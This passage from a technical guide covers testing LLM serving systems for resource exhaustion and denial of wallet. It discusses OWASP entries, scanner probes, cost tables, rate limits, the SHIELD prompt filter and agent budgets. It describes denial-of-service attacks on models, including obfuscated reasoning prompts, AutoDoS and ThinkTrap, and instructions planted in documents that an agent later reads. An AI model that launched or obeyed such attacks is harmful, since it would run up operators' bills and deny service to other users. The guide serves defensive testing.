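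Operators who install vLLM as part of a larger package may not know which version they have. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* contains vLLM 0.24.0, which is in the version range Ferris gives for the Nemotron-VL flaw. Memory use can also change between releases of a package for reasons unrelated to security. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.06* lists out-of-memory errors when serving gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on two of NVIDIA's smaller platforms, and recommends the previous release instead.

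A fix may cover only the default settings. The developers first responded to CVE-2025-62164 by switching off the affected feature by default, and GitLab's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) warns that the flaw remained for anyone who switched it back on. The tester should therefore repeat the tests with the optional features that the operator uses.

### What a clean fuzzing run shows

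A fuzzing run that finds nothing is evidence only against faults that its traces were likely to trigger, and nobody knows how likely they were to trigger an undiscovered bug. As with a failed search for sponge examples, the result is stronger evidence if the same fuzzer can find a known fault, such as the one in the SGLang release that crashed.

The rules for confirming a fault can also cause testers to miss real ones. If a cache fault appears in half of all runs and the tester repeats the trace nine times, the two-thirds rule requires at least six recurrences, which would happen only about 25% of the time. The strict rule keeps developers from investigating false alarms, but an operator should also keep a list of crashes and stalls that didn't recur.

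A clean result applies only to the features and kinds of input tested. Zhao and colleagues tested two vLLM versions, both in the range Ferris gives for the Nemotron-VL flaw. But GRIEF sent text to models that can't read images, so running the same test for longer would not have found the flaw.

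## What OWASP and security scanners test, and what a pass means

To decide whether a service is safe enough to release, security teams have to turn latency curves and fuzzing logs into a pass or a fail, often with the help of published risk lists and automated scanners. Most of this guidance describes the danger without giving a pass threshold, so the tester has to choose one.

### OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption

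The 2023 edition of OWASP's risk list for language-model applications had an entry called Model Denial of Service. The 2025 edition has a broader entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (runs of the model). It includes financial harm as well as slow or failed service. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software company's guide to the lists, the new entry also absorbed a separate 2023 entry on model theft.

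Four of the seven examples in LLM10:2025 concern resources: floods of inputs of varying length, denial of wallet, repeated inputs that exceed the context window, and queries that are unusually demanding to process. The other three concern copying the model or extracting information about it. Someone copying a model can send requests of ordinary size at an ordinary rate, so a service could do well in every load test and still be vulnerable to copying.

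Testers can easily overlook inputs that exceed the context window, because a working server refuses them. But the server must receive and tokenize the text before it can count the tokens, so testers should measure the CPU time and RAM that refusals use, as with the oversized audio files in the previous section.

OWASP recommends 15 mitigations in LLM10:2025, and about half of them manage load, including size limits, rate limits, timeouts and restrictions on queued actions. None includes a numerical threshold; inputs, for example, should stay within "reasonable size limits". That is understandable in a list meant for every kind of application, but it means that no application can pass or fail LLM10:2025 as written.

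The entry is LLM06:2026 in the new edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 was Excessive Agency, so test reports need to give the year with the number. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. OWASP now recommends cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent. The entry rose from tenth place to sixth, but a community vote makes up three-quarters of the ranking and incident data only a quarter, so the rank is a poor guide to how often such attacks happen.

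OWASP also has a separate incubator project, the *AI Testing Guide*, which contains 32 tests. Its test for resource exhaustion, AITG-INF-02 (Testing for Resource Exhaustion), is one of six infrastructure tests, while model extraction is covered by an application test. A team that runs only the application and model tests would skip resource exhaustion. That omission could matter even if the application rents its model through an API, because the team can still measure answer lengths and the bill without seeing the hardware.

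### Scanners and resilience tests

Giskard, which makes software for testing AI agents, describes two probes on its page *Denial Of Service*. Probes are automated tests that send prompts to an agent and check its responses. The Denial of Service probe sends prompts meant to make the agent write excessively long responses or use too much computation. The Reasoning DoS probe sends an obfuscated question with instructions to decode and answer it. According to a January 2026 version of the page, this probe compares latency and token count with those for the plain question and reports a vulnerability if performance is significantly worse.

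Comparing each question with its own plain version is a good design, but the verdict depends on what counts as significant. Suppose Qwen3-8B writes 400 tokens for the plain question and 2,000 for the obfuscated one, which would take about 11 and 56 seconds on the 48 GB card. That is five times the baseline, so a tester would report a vulnerability if the threshold were three times the baseline, but not if it were ten. Some of the extra tokens are also necessary, because the model has to decode the question before answering it. To estimate how many, the tester could ask the agent to decode the text without answering. If that takes 600 tokens, decoding and answering together account for 1,000 of the 2,000.

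*Misuse-Resilience Testing*, part of a security guide from the US research organisation RAND, uses "resilience" in two senses. The first is a system's ability to withstand and recover from crashes, network outages and faulty hardware. The second is a model's ability to stay within the product's intended boundaries when given adversarial prompts. To test the second, RAND describes a procedure from the evaluation firm Galtea in which testers define what is allowed, classify the input, judge the response and assign a score. The score doesn't measure time or memory, so a customer-service bot that took a minute to refuse each forbidden request could still get full marks.

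| Guidance | Input | Measure | Threshold | Left to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM10:2025 | Long, numerous or demanding requests | None specified | "Reasonable" limits | Lengths, load, latency and cost limits |
| Giskard, Denial of Service | Prompts meant to cause long or expensive responses | Response length or computation | "Excessively" long | Token limit, server load, number of attempts |
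| Giskard, Reasoning DoS | A plain question and an obfuscated version | Latency and token count | "Significant" worsening | The ratio that counts, and the work decoding needs |
| RAND | Adversarial prompts, and faults such as server crashes | Whether answers stay in scope, and whether the system recovers | None | Prompt length, time, memory, recovery time |

RAND also lists programs that generate load, including JMeter and Gatling. A tester could use them for the rising-load test described earlier, but would still have to choose the request sizes, the arrival rate and the latency limit.

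### What a request costs

For a service that charges by the token, the cost of a request is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose input tokens cost $5 per million and output tokens cost $25 per million. Zhang and colleagues list that output price for Claude Opus 4.6, and the input price is an assumption.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Amplification |
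|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,000 | 300 | $0.0125 | 1 |
| Short prompt, long answer | 100 | 5,000 | $0.126 | 10 |
| Long document, long answer | 32,768 | 8,192 | $0.369 | 29 |
| Very long prompt, short answer | 131,072 | 64 | $0.657 | 53 |

The very long prompt costs about five times as much as the short prompt with the long answer, but on Qwen3-8B the long answer would take more time, about 143 seconds compared with roughly 100. A test that ranks requests by cost can therefore order them differently from one that ranks them by time.

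A real cost calculation should use the billed token counts and the provider's prices on the day of the test, including any discount for cached prompt tokens.

### Who pays

An attacker who uses their own account pays for the attack. Ten short-prompt, long-answer requests a minute would cost about $1,800 a day. That would deter many people, but it wouldn't protect other users if the server ran short of memory, and the provider would be paid for requests that delayed its other customers. If the attacker uses a stolen API key, the key's owner pays.

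Denial of wallet is a greater danger when an application's operator pays for its users' requests. Suppose each free account can send 20 requests a day. An attacker with 200 accounts could send 4,000 requests for long answers and cost the operator about $500. A daily spending cap of $500 for the whole application would limit the loss, but an attacker who used it up would cause a denial of service, because nobody else could use the application until the next day.

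A cap of $0.50 a day for each account would work better. It would allow 40 ordinary questions and limit the attacker's 200 accounts to a combined $100 a day, but it would also stop an honest user from sending a single 131,072-token prompt.

If access is free and the provider runs its own GPUs, the attack adds little to the provider's bill, but other users wait longer. The main limit on the attacker is then the effort of creating accounts. An attacker may not need an account if they can plant instructions in a document that somebody else's agent reads. The agent's owner then pays for the extra work.

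### How limits affect long honest requests

A limit on input length is the best-supported defence because it sets a calculable maximum on the computation a single prompt can require. The limit should count tokens, since a character limit still allowed a sixfold difference in computation in the earlier example. Users with longer documents have to split them. By the prefill formula, Qwen3-8B needs 772 trillion operations to process a 32,768-token document whole and 536 trillion to process it in four equal parts. However, the model can't compare passages in different parts when it processes them separately.

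There is also good evidence for output limits. In the tests of runaway answers, the cap set the maximum length regardless of the prompt. But a cap also cuts off long answers for honest users. They can ask the model to continue, but the server then has to process the unfinished answer again as part of the next prompt, unless it is still in the cache. Asking the model to be concise is less disruptive in principle, but in BenchOverflow it also made most models' ordinary answers less complete.

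Rate limits that count requests don't account for request size. At ten requests a minute, a user asking the ordinary questions in the cost table would use 13,000 tokens a minute, while one who filled Qwen3-8B's configured window each time would use 409,600. A limit of 20,000 tokens a minute would prevent the heavier use but would also block every 32,768-token document. To allow such documents, the operator can let unused allowance build up, for example to 60,000 tokens. A user who has been idle for a few minutes could then send one immediately and another about every 100 seconds after that.

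A server doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be, so to enforce a strict token limit it has to reserve the maximum for each request and return the unused tokens. With a cap of 8,192 tokens per answer, three short questions sent together would require reserving more than 24,000 tokens, and the server would refuse the third even though all three answers might total only 900.

Rate limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. Li and colleagues claim that their ThinkTrap attack works under strict rate limits. This is plausible at 5 to 10 prompts a minute, but the doubts about their server results apply here too. Attackers can also spread requests over many accounts, an objection that *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) raises against an earlier defence that gave suspected attackers lower queue priority and a smaller token budget.

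Admission control means deciding whether to start a request based on available memory or queue space. Zhang and Wang's experiment with a shorter queue is evidence that it can help a service recover from overload, although the service refuses more requests while the overload lasts. Admission control tends to disadvantage long requests most. If a 180,000-token cache is 85% full, the remaining 27,000 tokens can hold many short requests but not a 32,768-token prompt. If the server lets the short requests go first, the long one may never start, so the operator should set a maximum wait after which it gets priority.

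A server can also pause long answers to process other requests. Li and colleagues tried this and acknowledge that it hurts anyone who needs a long essay or piece of code.

Timeouts stop requests that hang, but they also act as an output limit that gets stricter as the server slows down. At 28 milliseconds per token, a two-minute timeout allows Qwen3-8B to write about 4,200 tokens. If load doubles the time per token, the same timeout allows about 2,100. A legitimate request for 3,000 tokens would then fail after two minutes of decoding, and retrying it would make the overload worse. A timeout that resets whenever a token arrives would catch many hangs without cutting off slow answers, but it also needs an output cap.

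### Detecting expensive prompts

SHIELD is a filter designed to block hostile prompts before they reach the model. It first compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks, then searches the prompt for known attack fragments, and finally uses a separate language model to judge it. SHIELD blocks a prompt that fails any stage. If an attack gets through and causes a very long answer, other parts of the system isolate the text responsible, add it to the database and, for a new type of attack, revise the judging model's instructions.

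The table shows F1 scores on Llama 2. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that were hostile with the share of hostile prompts that the filter flagged, and 100 is perfect. The perplexity filter checks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the harm filter uses a language model to judge the prompt.

| Attack | SHIELD | Harm filter | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
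| AutoDoS | 100.0 | 87.6 | 36.5 |
| EOGen | 95.3 | 81.3 | 95.8 |
| GCG-DoS | 99.9 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.6 | 93.7 | 99.2 |

The perplexity filter does badly on AutoDoS because those prompts are fluent text. SHIELD does better there, but the perplexity filter scores slightly higher on EOGen, contrary to the paper's claim that SHIELD always has the highest score. Sivaroopan and colleagues put 15 examples of each attack into the database before the test, so these scores mostly measure how well SHIELD recognises types of attack it has already seen.

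The results provide little evidence about long honest requests, because the harmless prompts came from five public benchmarks that mostly contain short questions. These cover school mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, programming and graduate-level science. AutoDoS prompts look like requests for detailed reports with many parts. In one case study, SHIELD learns to recognise them by their excessive division into subtasks, but a consultant's genuine request for a 25-part report might look similar.

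Sivaroopan and colleagues set the first stage's similarity threshold so that it gave no false alarms on a validation set of 100 prompts. Even if all 100 were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 refusals per million requests. Catching attacks early saves time mainly on the attackers' requests, because every harmless prompt has to pass all three stages. These take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds, or nearly 1.8 seconds in total, which could use up most of the time operators usually allow for the first token in a chat.

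The language model that acts as judge can itself be attacked. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest giving it a small token budget and treating any prompt that exhausts the budget as suspicious. This protects the judge but could add to the false alarms on long or complicated requests.

### Testing with the limits on and off

A test run with the limits on measures what an attacker could do to the service as deployed. Turning the limits off, which should be done on an isolated server, shows how much the service depends on them.

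Suppose a server runs out of memory when long-answer prompts produce 12,000 tokens each with no output cap, but not when a cap limits them to 5,000. The service passes as deployed, but only as long as the cap works on every route into the server. Such limits can fail, as with the vLLM flaw that let video frames bypass one. If the server didn't run out of memory in either test, a mistake in the settings would matter less.

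If answers still reach 12,000 tokens with the cap on, the cap isn't being enforced. *Token Amplification* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, warns about caps that log an overrun without stopping it. The server might also struggle only when the limits are on, for example because clients keep resending requests it has refused.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends checking that an agent's controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise the tester can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. For prompt injection, it also recommends sending test inputs through the production filters instead of directly to the model. Both recommendations also apply to resource tests. The page's short list of key threats to generative AI omits resource exhaustion, although OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* includes it, so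 a tester relying on the short list would not test for it.

A service could pass every attack test by refusing nearly everything, so the tester should also send a set of long, legitimate jobs with the limits on and off. If 299 randomly chosen jobs all finish with the limits on, the tester can be 95% confident that the limits would stop fewer than 1% of such jobs.

### Agents that make many calls

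An agent can use a great deal of computation without making any unusual request. Suppose its first prompt has 4,000 tokens. Each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 300 written by the model and 700 returned by a tool, and the agent resends the whole history every time. Over n calls, the total input is:

input tokens = 4,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

Ten calls use 85,000 input tokens and cost $0.50 at the prices above. Forty calls use 940,000 and cost $5.00, so four times as many calls cost ten times as much. The longest prompt is 43,000 tokens. Every call in the longer run would stay within limits of 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per request. Prefix caching can make the repeated input cheaper to process, but it doesn't limit the number of calls.

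Zhang and colleagues cite work in which an agent's run grew past 60,000 tokens with manipulated tools, which is a reason to measure whole tasks. A tester can do this without a hostile tool by making a test version of an ordinary tool return errors, incomplete results or very long results, then recording the total calls, tokens and cost before the agent stops. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing agents with tool errors and a full context window.

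A limit on calls per agent can still fail if agents start other agents, so the budget has to cover the whole task. If one agent starts five helpers and each helper starts five more, 31 agents are running. At ten calls each, the task costs $15.50, although no agent has exceeded a ten-call limit.

Microsoft's *TokenOps* describes a system that keeps such a budget for each agent run. It first tries to steer the run, for example by switching to a cheaper model, shortening the prompt or fixing a broken loop. If that fails, it halts the run until an operator restarts it. Halting is a last resort because stopping a legitimate run causes the outage the operator wanted to avoid.

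By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the amount spent and updates the shared record after each call. This keeps the check fast, but simultaneous calls could all pass before any is recorded. If a run has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget and starts 20 calls at $0.20 each, the total could reach $8.90. Budget tests should therefore include parallel calls.

### Reporting a pass

To make a pass useful, the report should state the test conditions along with the result, as in "With a 5,000-token output cap and a limit of 20,000 tokens a minute per account, the 99th percentile of other users' time to first token stayed below two seconds, and all 299 long legitimate jobs finished." It should also give the hardware, software version, load and results with the limits off.

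OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting the success rate of an attack on an agent instead of a single pass or fail, because a model's responses vary. In its procedure for prompt injection, a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to send the input. For resource tests, the operator can measure that harm in seconds of delay for other users or dollars billed.

Respan advises teams to label untested categories as untested. The same caution applies to system cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. If a card doesn't mention resource exhaustion, readers shouldn't assume the model passed. Developers could usefully report the distribution of answer lengths, including hidden reasoning, because those figures, unlike latency and memory, also apply to other servers running the same model with the same settings.
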